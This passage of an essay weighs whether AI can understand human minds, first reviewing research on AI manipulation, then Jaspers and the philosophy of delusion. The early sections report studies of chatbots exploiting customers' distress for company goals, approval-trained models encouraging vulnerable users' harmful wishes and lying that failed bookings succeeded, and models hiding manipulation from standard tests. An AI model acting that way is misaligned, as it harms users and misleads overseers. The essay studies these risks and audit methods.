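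Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to a logic machine, and they are good at working out what people mean. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model would still act against a customer's interests. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked a chatbot whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without instructions to promote the voucher, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline secretly instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

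Fourteen of the 15 models in the study pushed the option the company wanted. The researchers had set the company's goal as the opposite of what each model consistently recommended without instructions, so these models steered customers away from the option they would otherwise have recommended. Loosemore could fairly answer that the models were obeying the company, and that a machine defying its makers is a different matter, but the models' understanding still didn't protect the customer.

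It may also be hard to tell whether an AI has adopted human values or only learned how to behave. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* describes a person very high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed well into life that people cried deliberately, to get sympathy. The person was socially successful, even charismatic, and only realised the pain was real when a partner was crying in their arms. An AI might likewise pass every test while misunderstanding why people act as they do. Or it might, like some humans, behave well only while people can hold it to account.

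### What a recommender can do with our weaknesses

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns against giving an AI a detailed account of human mistakes. Armstrong had earlier helped prove the theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, which might suggest giving an AI such an account. The paper considers an AI that wants something from people and has limited power over them. An AI that knows only their preferences has to offer them something they value in return, while one that knows only their irrationalities has nothing to offer and can get its way only by exploiting them. For example, a cinema that knows a man loves westerns can sell him a ticket to one. If it knows only that he can't bear to leave a story unfinished, it can show him the first half of any film and charge him for the second.

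Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe how the video relates to preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. The user has five matching numbers for tastes and five for susceptibility to tricks. Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ<sub>p</sub> is the distance between its tricks and the user's susceptibilities. Then

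probability of watching to the end = exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>²

The benefit is relative to whatever else the user would have done with the time, which counts as 0, so watching is worthwhile only if Δ<sub>R</sub>² is below 0.1. Two invented videos show how the best video for the recommender can be the wrong one for the user.

| Video | Δ<sub>R</sub>² | Δ<sub>p</sub>² | Chance of watching to the end | Benefit to the user |
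|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the user's tastes, few effective tricks | 0.07 | 0.70 | 46% | +3 |
| Further from the user's tastes, well-aimed tricks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 77% | −2 |

The simulation gave similar results, averaged over 150 users. A recommender that had complete information about the user and optimized only for completed views got them about 77% of the time, and the user's benefit was about −2.4. An aligned recommender, which always picked the video the user would most enjoy, got completed views about 46% of the time, and the user's benefit was about +3.

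Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. But their simulation doesn't test this independently, because its two formulas determine the answer. In the first, preferences and irrationalities affect completed views symmetrically, so a recommender that knows only one of them gets as many completed views as a recommender that knows only the other. In the second, users benefit only from videos that match their tastes, so exploiting their susceptibilities can't benefit them.

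The simulation is stronger evidence that the recommender's goal matters. The aligned recommender picked videos only by the user's taste, so learning the user's weaknesses would not have changed its choices. Every recommender whose goal was completed views left users worse off, including the one that started with no information about them.

The recommender that started out knowing only the user's tastes did the least harm at first, but it gradually learned the user's weaknesses from which videos they finished, and its results moved towards −2.4. In another version, the recommender learned one fact about the user from each video the user rejected, and it soon performed almost as well as the one that knew everything. If an AI has the wrong goal and can watch how people respond, withholding knowledge of human weaknesses therefore only delays the harm.

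### Should an AI model people at all?

A more drastic precaution is to build AI without a human model, meaning any part that represents how people think, choose or react. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, calls for safety researchers to put more effort into this, mainly because the work of an AI that models people is harder to check.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design a city's transport system. Suppose half of its designs are good, and the planners who check them approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI has learned what planners like, so they still approve 90% of the good designs but also approve all the bad ones. Then only about 47% of the approved designs are good, even though the planners are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old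 tests instead of the material, so that the better the student does, the worse the score is as a measure of what they know.

They also worry that a bug could accidentally reverse an AI's goal. A puzzle-solving AI would then fail at puzzles, but an AI with a detailed model of what people want might pursue whatever they want least. OpenAI once made such a mistake while training a language model on human ratings. The error reversed the ratings, and the model learned to produce only fluent, sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to mark lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

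Other reasons are more speculative. Someone could blackmail an AI that cares about people by threatening to hurt them. A very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. And an AI that predicts how people pursue goals might develop a part that pursues its own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

They admit that an AI without human models would be harder to make useful. A brilliant theorem prover doesn't by itself make anyone's life better. Someone still has to turn what people want into tasks that an AI can do without knowing about people. Even the task of designing a transport system contains some information about people, because the system is for human passengers.

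In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that an AI that doesn't model people would be much less useful because it would have far fewer facts about what they want. Each yes-or-no fact of this kind can halve the range of things an AI might do, so 20 of them can narrow a million possibilities to one. Developers who cared less about safety could then build a better AI by modeling people, so the critic thought avoiding such models would help mainly if one developer were far ahead or if countries coordinated very closely. Others doubted that anyone could leave people out completely, since even writing a rule against side effects requires deciding which changes to the world matter.

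Kumar and Garrabrant's case is strongest for narrow tasks. A chess program trained only through self-play can't flatter anyone, and it doesn't need that ability to play chess. But a hospital robot with no model of porters will keep colliding with them. Developers have already chosen to train general assistants on human text. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world.

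### How AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems can have a great deal of influence over people, which makes fears about exploitation more serious. AI systems and human experts tried to change people's views on British policy issues in written conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to charity.

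The AI seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

This need not involve irrationality. A reasonable person should change their mind after hearing many good arguments they hadn't considered, and even an ideal reasoner can be misled by a one-sided selection of true facts. People may instead be using a mental shortcut, taking a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. Either way, the AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information than a person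 can, rather than from knowing each listener's weak points.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Persuasion is much harder when the AI has to hide it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small shift. Among people who had been using the ordinary chatbot, a single openly persuasive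 conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was trying to persuade never encountered the argument. But people whose conversations gave it more chances were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Some people also noticed the attempt to persuade them. On average, those the chatbot was trying to persuade rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

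The chatbot had weeks to get to know its users, and many had started by giving it a summary of their preferences from the AI they used before. This familiarity didn't give it much hidden influence on their opinions. However, it was instructed to argue for a position, not to look for personal weaknesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about an AI that does look for them.

### When the target is vulnerable

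In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied whether an AI might learn to look for weaknesses without being told to. They trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a few gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from how they came across and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

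This makes the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, because the tests didn't resemble conversations with the vulnerable 2%. Adding safety examples to the training helped little. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better, but in a booking task it made matters worse in one way, because the model learned to talk users out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through.

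These models are old and weak by current standards, and their users were simulated, but the experiment shows how training on approval can create a motive that nobody intended. In the therapy setting, the model exploited something like irrationality, since it earned approval by encouraging wishes that many real people would reject on reflection. The lie about the booking would have fooled even a perfectly rational customer, because users couldn't see that the booking had failed.

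Jiang and colleagues' study of company chatbots shows that AI can exploit vulnerabilities other than irrationality. The study compared customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as whether the customer felt anxious or calm, or whether money was tight or not an issue. Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or money trouble to push the company's option. Among the nine open models, money trouble had a larger effect than distress, though being short of money isn't a mistake in reasoning. Customers who said they understood little about the subject were exploited slightly less often than those who said they knew a lot.

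The study measured what the chatbots wrote but didn't check whether real customers would have followed their suggestions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's attempts to manipulate people separately from its success, in experiments on policy, finance and health in three countries. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

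Two OpenAI models behaved differently from the rest. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it more often, but was less likely to exploit money trouble than to exploit the comparison message. It told one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it had been instructed to sell. These two models seem unlikely to have understood customers less well than the others did. More plausibly, their training gave them a different disposition.

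### One model of mistakes, two uses

An AI that infers what people want from their behaviour needs a model of their mistakes, and it could use the same model to exploit them. The man at the cake counter, for example, resolves the day before to skip the cake but eats it once he is there. An app could use the formula for his present bias to help him, by taking his lunch order the day before and sticking to it. It could also use the formula to sell him cake, by waiting until he was at the counter to take his order.

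The same is true of more severe irrationality. Suppose an AI understood how each coincidence adds to the fears of the man who reads messages in his neighbours' curtains. It could use that knowledge to avoid making his fears worse, but a company selling security cameras could use it to find the best moment to show him an advertisement.

Gorman and Armstrong propose that the AI learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases and then working out their values from their behaviour. But it is hard to say what "directly" means, and they point out that people often don't say what they really want. Developers would therefore still need normative assumptions, and Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complicated to write by hand. They expect developers to add assumptions gradually and correct the AI as they go, so they want it to know as much as possible about people's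 preferences before it becomes powerful.

Even then, values and weaknesses may be hard to separate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn each user's preferences, but warns that a model that understood someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor manipulation to that person. Such a model could also slowly change what the person wants to suit the developer. Language models have already been trained on many accounts of people's mistakes, so it is too late to keep general facts about human weaknesses from them.

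A more modest version of the proposal might still work in particular cases. The lunch app could ask the man once, when he isn't hungry, which of his choices it should follow, and then obey the answer. It wouldn't need a model of his weaknesses, so it would have much less to exploit. This still requires the normative assumption that his calmer judgement counts for more. The approach would be less useful to someone in psychosis, who may be just as certain of the delusion when calm.

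Another approach is to accept that the AI will understand people's mistakes, but to give it no reason to exploit them. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, changing the goal from completed views to enjoyment improved the user's result by more than 5 points. For chatbots, this would mean not training them simply to win users' immediate approval. But Williams and colleagues warn that paid raters and AI judges can be fooled too, so replacing users with either wouldn't remove the problem. Paid raters still have an advantage over users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge it and so can't tailor its tricks to that person.

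People outside the company could also check what chatbots say. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so auditors could send the chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes. Jiang and colleagues trained software to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from other sales pitches, and the best version was right 83% of the time. Proving that a company was behind those replies was much harder. When companies told the chatbot to hide its goal, software trained only on openly stated goals did little better than chance, though training on several styles of instruction helped considerably. The researchers suggest that platforms could require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals.

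Some exploitation wouldn't show up in the wording. An auditor who read the lunch app's messages would find only a fair question about whether the man wanted cake today. To see the problem, the auditor would have to know that the man had decided the day before, and that the app had waited until he reached the counter to ask.

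## Can madness be understood, or only explained?

The lunch app could exploit the man at the cake counter just by predicting when he would give in. Empathic understanding, which some people think a machine will never have, also requires a sense of what temptation feels like. Karl Jaspers, whose *General Psychopathology* (1913) taught generations of psychiatrists how to describe their patients' experiences, argued that in some cases people lack empathic understanding too.

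### Following a thought and finding a cause

Jaspers distinguished two ways of knowing about mental illness. To explain a symptom, a psychiatrist observes many cases, as a scientist would, and finds that one kind of event regularly goes with another. To understand it, the psychiatrist enters into one person's situation and sees, without needing statistics, how one mental event grows out of another. Hoerl's *Jaspers on explaining and understanding in psychiatry* quotes Jaspers's examples: people who are attacked become angry and defend themselves, and "cheated persons grow suspicious".

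Statistics can't refute such a connection either. Jaspers thought we can understand how autumn might lead a person to suicide. Suicides peak in spring, but the connection could still hold in a single case. He also warned that a connection can seem self-evident and still be false. He found Nietzsche's account of how weakness and suffering give rise to moral demands convincing, but accepted that it might be wrong about how Christianity began. When an account of someone's mind only seems to fit, Jaspers called it interpretation rather than understanding.

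If understanding and explanation are both about what leads to what, it isn't obvious how they differ. Hoerl suggests that understanding concerns what caused what on a particular occasion, while explanation concerns what generally causes what.

*Understanding understanding in psychiatry* (Gough, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Static understanding is a clear grasp of what a patient's experience is like. The psychiatrist gets it by watching the patient's gestures, asking questions and reading what the patient has written. Genetic understanding is a grasp of how one experience emerges from another, as when a betrayed lover becomes jealous. It corresponds to what this report calls empathic understanding. A psychiatrist might have only static understanding if they learn exactly how a patient's dread feels but don't see what gave rise to it.

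### A betrayed husband and a twitching curtain

Moritz Klink, as Jaspers called him in a 1913 paper, was a day labourer in Mannheim whose marriage was unhappy and sometimes violent. In 1911 he threw out a lodger, Martin Bauer, who was having an affair with his wife. Bauer and his brother beat him with a length of cable, and soon afterwards his wife left with Bauer. Klink sold the furniture, and his workmates taunted him. In June he found his wife at her sister's home, saw that Bauer was there too, and left alone, afraid of him.

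If Klink had then suspected every man who spoke to his wife, anyone could have followed his thinking. His thinking a week later is harder to follow. He thought people had climbed onto the roof and were shooting at him with revolvers, though he saw only smoke and heard no shots. Two days later, at the labour exchange, he seemed to see Bauer point a revolver at him. He later thought most of this was probably his illness. He recovered within about three weeks.

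We can understand why Klink's psychosis was about Bauer. But that doesn't explain why he became psychotic at all, when most betrayed husbands don't. Jaspers insisted that psychiatrists always need causal explanations, however much of an illness they understand.

In other cases, he thought, we can't follow how even the content of a delusion arose. He called these primary delusions. Kiran and Chaudhury (2009) explain in *Understanding delusions* that for Jaspers a primary delusion is an experience more than a judgement. The man who reads messages in his neighbours' curtains sees the same curtain as everyone else, but he sees it as a signal straight away, without first noticing it move, wondering why and concluding that somebody is signalling. Psychiatrists call this a delusional perception. The man's weeks alone may have prepared him for it, but they don't let us understand how he came to see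 a message in a curtain.

Jaspers called such delusions "un-understandable" because of how they arise, not how odd they sound. Kendler and Campbell (2013), in *Expanding the domain of the understandable in psychiatric illness*, describe a young woman convinced that cameras were hidden in her flat. After a fight with her boyfriend, she had begun to hear voices that commented on whatever she did, even how she scrubbed potatoes. She wondered how they could see her in every room, and remembered that an electrician had come the week before. She searched the light fittings, found nothing, and decided that the cameras must be somewhere she couldn't reach. Given the voices, each step makes sense. Jaspers would have called her belief delusion-like and kept the word "delusion" for cases like the curtain.

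But it is difficult to show that a delusion has no understandable origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it may come from a painful experience that other people don't know about. If the woman had kept quiet about the voices, her cameras would have seemed to have no understandable origin. So a psychiatrist who finds a delusion un-understandable may not have learned enough about the patient.

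### Using neuroscience to empathise

The psychiatrist Kendler and the philosopher Campbell think Jaspers was wrong to treat the limit as fixed. They propose "explanation-aided understanding", in which a scientific account of what has gone wrong in the brain helps us imagine what the patient is going through. They illustrate it with two symptoms Jaspers considered beyond empathy.

One is the sense that ordinary events carry a personal meaning. Kendler and Campbell apply the aberrant salience account, which the table of curtain mornings is also based on. They imagine Mr X, who is watching the news when his dopamine system misfires. Whatever the newsreader is saying suddenly feels important, and Mr X tries to work out why. He notices that the newsreader is looking straight at him, and begins to suspect a hidden message.

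To make this familiar, they describe someone waiting at an airport who thinks they see a loved one in the crowd, rushes forward and finds a stranger. The joy was real, but it was attached to the wrong person. They compare the eerie mood that often comes before a delusion to a film that pans slowly across a quiet suburb until the violins start, and anything on the screen might matter even though nothing has happened.

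The other symptom is the feeling that someone else is moving one's body. One patient said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." According to the theory, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a monitoring system a copy of the command and a prediction of the sensations the movement should produce. The system compares the prediction with what actually happens. If they match, the movement feels like one's own. In schizophrenia, the copy may sometimes fail to arrive, so a movement the patient made on purpose feels as if it came from outside.

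You can rest your elbow on the arm of a chair and raise your forearm halfway to vertical, then let a friend raise it the same way. The movement is the same, but it feels like yours only when you raise the arm yourself. Kendler and Campbell think a psychiatrist who has done this could grasp what a patient's experience must be like.

These comparisons help us imagine each part of the symptoms, but not the whole. The mistake at the airport ends as soon as the stranger's face comes into view, but Mr X's conviction may last for months. An arm that a friend lifts is limp, while the patient's fingers pick up a pen quite skilfully.

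Kendler and Campbell also say their argument would hold even if these particular theories were false, since the theories are only examples of what science may find. But an individual act of empathy does depend on the truth of the theory behind it. If the monitoring theory is false, the psychiatrist with the raised arm has vividly imagined something the patient isn't going through, which Jaspers would have called an interpretation.

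They accept two limits of their own. Some symptoms, perhaps including the jerking movements of Huntington's disease, may arise from processes that never reach consciousness, which would leave nothing to empathise with. And an explanation helps us empathise only if it refers to experiences that we have had. For example, we could know exactly how bats navigate by sound and still not know what it is like to be a bat.

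### Three ways to be incomprehensible

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for several problems. Wendler and Fuchs (2023), in *Understanding incomprehensibility*, separate three of them, and all could apply to the man with the curtains:

| | What is missing | In the case of the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Inexplicability | A known cause | Nobody can say what has changed in his brain |
| Un-understandability | A motive in his earlier mental life | Nothing he felt or thought before leads to the message |
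| Obscurity | Empathy with the experience | Nobody else can feel what it is like to see the curtain as he does |

Neuroscience may yet find the cause of madness that we can't currently explain. Knowing the cause wouldn't necessarily reveal a motive, and it might not help anyone empathise. Kendler and Campbell propose a way to use causal explanation to make empathy possible, but it works only when the cause points to a familiar experience.

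Wendler and Fuchs also think psychiatry pays too much attention to what deluded people believe and too little to how their experience has changed. They favour the view that schizophrenia disturbs the basic sense that one's experiences are one's own. On this view, a person may feel cut off from their body and threatened by other people, and their strange beliefs are partly an attempt to put this into words. If so, arguing about whether the neighbours are really signalling would miss most of what is wrong.

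Jaspers' contemporary Ludwig Binswanger was more hopeful. He thought schizophrenia was a damaged but understandable way of living in the world, and that we can discover the limits of empathy only by learning to empathise better. Wendler and Fuchs draw on both men. They want psychiatrists to acknowledge that some experiences are incomprehensible, and then to study how this comes about. Jaspers warned that wanting too much for the patient to make sense leads people to overlook the facts.

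Gough would prefer to drop the distinction between understanding and explanation. Nineteenth-century historians and philosophers developed it to protect the study of history from the methods of physics, and Gough argues that none of their reasons applies to psychiatry. They said the human sciences seek insight into human life, not general laws, but psychiatry exists to help people who are ill. They also said historical events happen only once, but many people become depressed, and psychiatrists need to know what those cases share. Their best reason was that we can put ourselves in another person's place, but not in an atom's. Gough accepts this, but thinks it shows only that psychiatrists have an extra source of information.

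Gough's main complaint is that Jaspers told psychiatrists to set aside theories of the brain while they tried to understand a patient, which rules out the help that Kendler and Campbell describe. Gough wants to keep one part of Jaspers' project, the attempt to turn ordinary empathy into a careful method, and to use brain science and empathy to correct each other.

This seems right as advice to psychiatrists, who have no reason to ignore useful information. But it doesn't settle whether there are delusions that nobody can follow, however much information they have.

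### The impostor in the family

In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a spouse or relative. It makes a good test because researchers know something about its cause.

Most people's bodies respond more strongly to a familiar face than to an unfamiliar one, even before they think about it. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) reports that this difference is missing in people with Capgras delusion. Suppose a man looks at his wife and recognises every feature, but feels none of what he usually feels. He might well think that this woman only looks like his wife.

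But that can't be the whole cause, because people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, lack the same response and don't believe their relatives are impostors. Many researchers therefore think a second factor is involved. Some think it is a reasoning bias that makes the patient accept the idea. Others think the idea is a reasonable guess at first, and the fault lies in keeping it despite mounting evidence against it. In the version Gough describes, the patient can't control their attention well enough to examine the thought and reject it.

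Gough thinks this account lets us empathise, because everybody knows what it is like to find something odd or be unable to concentrate. The missing warmth makes the man's first thought easy to follow, but his persistence is harder to follow. His wife remembers their wedding, knows where he hides the spare key and is in tears because he won't let her in. Most of us have been too distracted to check an idea, but not for months with so much at stake.

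Capgras may not be a fair test of Jaspers' claim. If the man infers an impostor from a missing feeling, his belief grew out of an earlier experience, so by Jaspers' standard it is only delusion-like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival theory, in which his wife already looks like an impostor to him and he believes what he sees without inferring anything. That would be much closer to the curtain case, and much harder to follow. So whether we can understand Capgras depends partly on which scientific theory is true. This supports Kendler and Campbell on at least one point, that nobody could have correctly drawn the line between what can and can't be understood by empathy alone.

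### Does a person have to be rational to have beliefs?

According to an influential argument in the philosophy of mind, the man might not believe that his wife is an impostor, though everyone so far has assumed that he does.

When he says, "That woman is not my wife," he might mean it literally, but he might also be joking or using "wife" to mean something else. To take him at his word, a listener has to assume that he knows roughly what a wife is, that he usually says what he thinks, and that most of his other beliefs are sensible. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the principle of charity. We can work out what people mean and believe only if we assume that they are largely consistent and largely right about the world. The man at the cake counter posed a similar problem, since his behaviour alone couldn't show what he wanted.

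Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a related idea. Taking this stance towards something means working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and wants. For Dennett, having beliefs is largely a matter of being predictable in this way.

If these philosophers are right, a sufficiently irrational person would have no beliefs to interpret. Hoerl points out that either a delusion must then make rational sense or the patient must not really believe it, and that both options are implausible. Common sense and psychiatry both suggest that an illness can damage someone's reason and still leave them with plenty of beliefs.

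In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels present the conflict as three claims that can't all be true. Philosophers have tried rejecting each claim, but the Capgras delusion is hard to account for whichever one they reject.

| Claim | Why someone might reject it | The trouble with Capgras |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions are beliefs | The patient only imagines an impostor, and mistakes this for believing in one | Patients insist on it sincerely, defend it and sometimes attack the supposed impostor |
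| Delusions fail even minimal standards of rationality | The delusion is a reasonable explanation of a strange experience | A brain injury would be a much more likely explanation |
| Anyone with beliefs is at least minimally rational | Deluded people are counterexamples | Most of what these patients think and do is perfectly ordinary |

John Campbell, Kendler's co-author, has proposed that psychiatry can explain beliefs without finding rational links between them. *Against Explanatory Minimalism in Psychiatry* (Thornton, 2015) discusses his example of someone who sees a man stroking his chin and comes to believe that the man thinks they need a shave. The inference is poor. But if changing the person's belief about the chin-stroking would reliably change their belief about the shave, then the first belief causes the second, and Campbell thinks a psychiatrist needs nothing more. Thornton objects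 that this doesn't tell us why these states are beliefs. If we discovered that restoring a man's warm response to faces removed his delusion that his wife is an impostor, we would know how to change his state of mind, but we would still need a reason to describe that state as a belief about his wife.

### Bortolotti's reply

Lisa Bortolotti, one of the best-known defenders of the view that delusions are beliefs, rejects the third claim in the table. She and Miyazono answer two arguments that delusions aren't beliefs.

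One argument that delusions aren't beliefs is that beliefs respond to evidence and delusions don't. For example, one young woman was convinced that she was dead. She agreed that dead people don't usually move or talk, and that she was doing both, but she remained convinced. Bortolotti and Miyazono reply that everyone accepts prejudices and superstitions as beliefs, even though people also hold on to these despite the evidence against them.

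The other argument is that beliefs guide action, and people often fail to act on their delusions. Porcher, in *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, quotes the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who noticed over a century ago that patients who claimed to be kings and popes mostly did quite banal work on his wards. Another patient said the nurses were poisoning him but ate the food they brought. But many people do act on delusions, for example by moving to another city or breaking with their families. Healthy people don't always act on what they believe either, and illnesses such as schizophrenia often weaken motivation.

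Some people with Capgras are hostile to the impostor, but others show no concern about where their real husband or wife has gone. To think about the second group, Tumulty, in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, distinguishes between suppressing an urge to act on a belief and having no such urge. Someone planning a surprise party says nothing about it in front of the guest, but we don't doubt that they believe the party is going ahead, because they are disposed to talk about it and are holding back. A man who says his wife has been abducted might likewise hold back from looking for her, for fear that doctors will lock him up. But if he feels no urge to look, part of what we normally expect of this belief is missing, and it is less clear that he has it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer to whether someone in such a case has the belief.

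Bortolotti holds that delusions differ only in degree from everyday irrational beliefs. Her reply works against anyone who requires believers to be highly rational, but Smithies and colleagues argue that it doesn't count against a more modest requirement. If a superstitious person is rational enough to have beliefs, and a deluded person is only somewhat less rational, then the deluded person may be rational enough too.

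### A coherent background

*A Davidsonian perspective on psychiatric delusions* (Reimer, 2011) defends Davidson by arguing that delusions are perfectly compatible with his view. On that view, a thought is the thought it is only because of how it fits into a pattern of other thoughts. A delusion can disrupt the pattern without destroying it, and we can recognize the disruption only because the rest of the pattern is there.

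Capgras fits this description better than most delusions. Smithies and colleagues quote a description of it as an "island of irrationality within a sea of rationality". The man who thinks his wife is an impostor knows what marriage is, what an impostor is and what his wife looks like. Without this knowledge he couldn't have the delusion, and his doctor couldn't recognise it as one. Interpreting everything else he says charitably reveals the one belief that doesn't fit.

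The defence is weaker for people whose thinking has broken down more widely. If someone's remarks hardly connect with one another, a follower of Davidson could say that there is too little pattern left to tell what the person believes, or whether they believe anything definite. This may be true of some moments in a severe psychosis, but it would be dangerous to conclude too early. As the case of the woman with the cameras shows, what looks like nonsense may make sense once somebody asks the right question.

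### "As bizarrely irrational as you like"

Smithies and colleagues agree that no actual delusion refutes the modest requirement. They still reject it because they think we can conceive of people who don't meet it. They write that believers can be "as bizarrely irrational as you like".

Smithies and colleagues begin by noting that real Capgras patients all say, with apparent sincerity, that their delusion is true, though only some act on it and some reason about it better than others. We normally treat such a statement as settling what the person believes. Smithies and colleagues think we do so because it shows that the person feels convinced, and they argue that being disposed to feel convinced of something is enough for believing it.

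They then imagine "super-Capgras". Whenever this patient considers whether his wife is an impostor, he feels certain that she is. But the feeling isn't based on any evidence, and it has no sensible effect on what he thinks, does or even says. They argue that he still believes it, since from his own point of view nothing could be more obvious. They extend the case to someone whose beliefs are all like this, and then to a whole community of such people, borrowing David Lewis's figure of the madman.

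Schwitzgebel would reply that belief involves many dispositions, and that a feeling without the rest isn't enough. It is also unclear what would make the feeling a conviction about the man's wife. An ordinary patient's conviction is tied to memories of his wife, the sight of her face and how he treats her. In super-Capgras, none of these ties works in a sensible way. Smithies and colleagues suggest that what the feeling is like may help to fix what it is about, but their case depends on a full theory of this, which they leave for another occasion.

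Even if they are right, an interpreter gains little, because they concede that other people couldn't tell what this patient believes when everything he says and does is disordered. Rationality might then be unnecessary for having beliefs but still be at least partly necessary for anyone else to find out what those beliefs are.

### What we can ask of an interpreter

Unlike with the super-Capgras patient, we know fairly well what the man with the curtains believes, because he keeps his blinds down and can say what he thinks half-drawn curtains mean. But according to Jaspers, we can't follow how he gets from the twitch of a curtain to a message. If Jaspers is right, the same is true of psychiatrists, relatives and everyone else who hasn't been through something similar. People still help patients like him, using what they know about how such illnesses develop and what tends to relieve them.

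Most people can't follow that step either, so it would be unfair to deny that a machine understands madness only because it can't. We could still expect an interpreter to follow what people ordinarily can, such as how Klink came to fear Bauer, or how a woman who heard voices came to search her light fittings, and to notice where it can no longer follow. Jaspers' warning about wanting patients to make sense applies here, because almost anyone could invent a plausible story about a lonely man who longs for a sign from his neighbours, and it might be moving and completely wrong.

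The comparison is less favourable to a machine if Kendler and Campbell are right. They think people can extend their empathy by connecting an explanation with their own experiences, such as greeting a stranger by mistake. An interpreter with no such experience might know the neuroscience perfectly but have nothing to connect it with.

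## What does it take to understand a mind built differently from one's own?

Philosophers have two main accounts of how people understand one another, and these differ on how well an interpreter who has had no human experiences could understand people.

### Theory and simulation

Suppose Martha is about to learn that her house has burned down, and a friend wants to predict what she will do. According to theory-theory, the friend uses folk psychology, a body of knowledge about how beliefs, desires and feelings lead to actions. The friend has probably never put most of this knowledge into words. David Lewis, who invented the figure of the madman, held this view. Smithies and colleagues quote his summary: "Folk psychology says that we make sense."

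According to simulation theory, the friend uses her own mind as a model. She imagines losing her own house, sees what thoughts follow, and expects Martha to have similar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains that, on this view, we don't need general information about how people's minds work. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the idea independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later developed a different version.

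Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, distinguish two kinds of simulation. One is to put yourself in the other person's actual situation. If Nichols wants to know what a strong psychoactive drug will do to Stich, he can take it himself. The other is to imagine the situation, as Martha's friend does, which works only if pretend beliefs affect the friend's thinking in much the same way as real ones. Stich and Nichols think people obviously do the first, but that we need evidence that they do the second.

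If simulation theory is right, a mind unlike ours can't understand us in the ways we differ from it. A machine with no dopamine system can't learn what amphetamine does to people by taking it, and one that never tires will learn nothing about the end of a night shift by imagining that it is working one. If theory-theory is right, the machine can learn that exhausted people snap at their colleagues by reading about it, or in much the same way a child does.

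We can't tell from language models' failures which account fits the models. GPT-4o, for example, expected people to gamble more rationally than they do. It might have been projecting its own way of choosing onto them, or it might have learned a flattering theory of people from books.

### A spare heart

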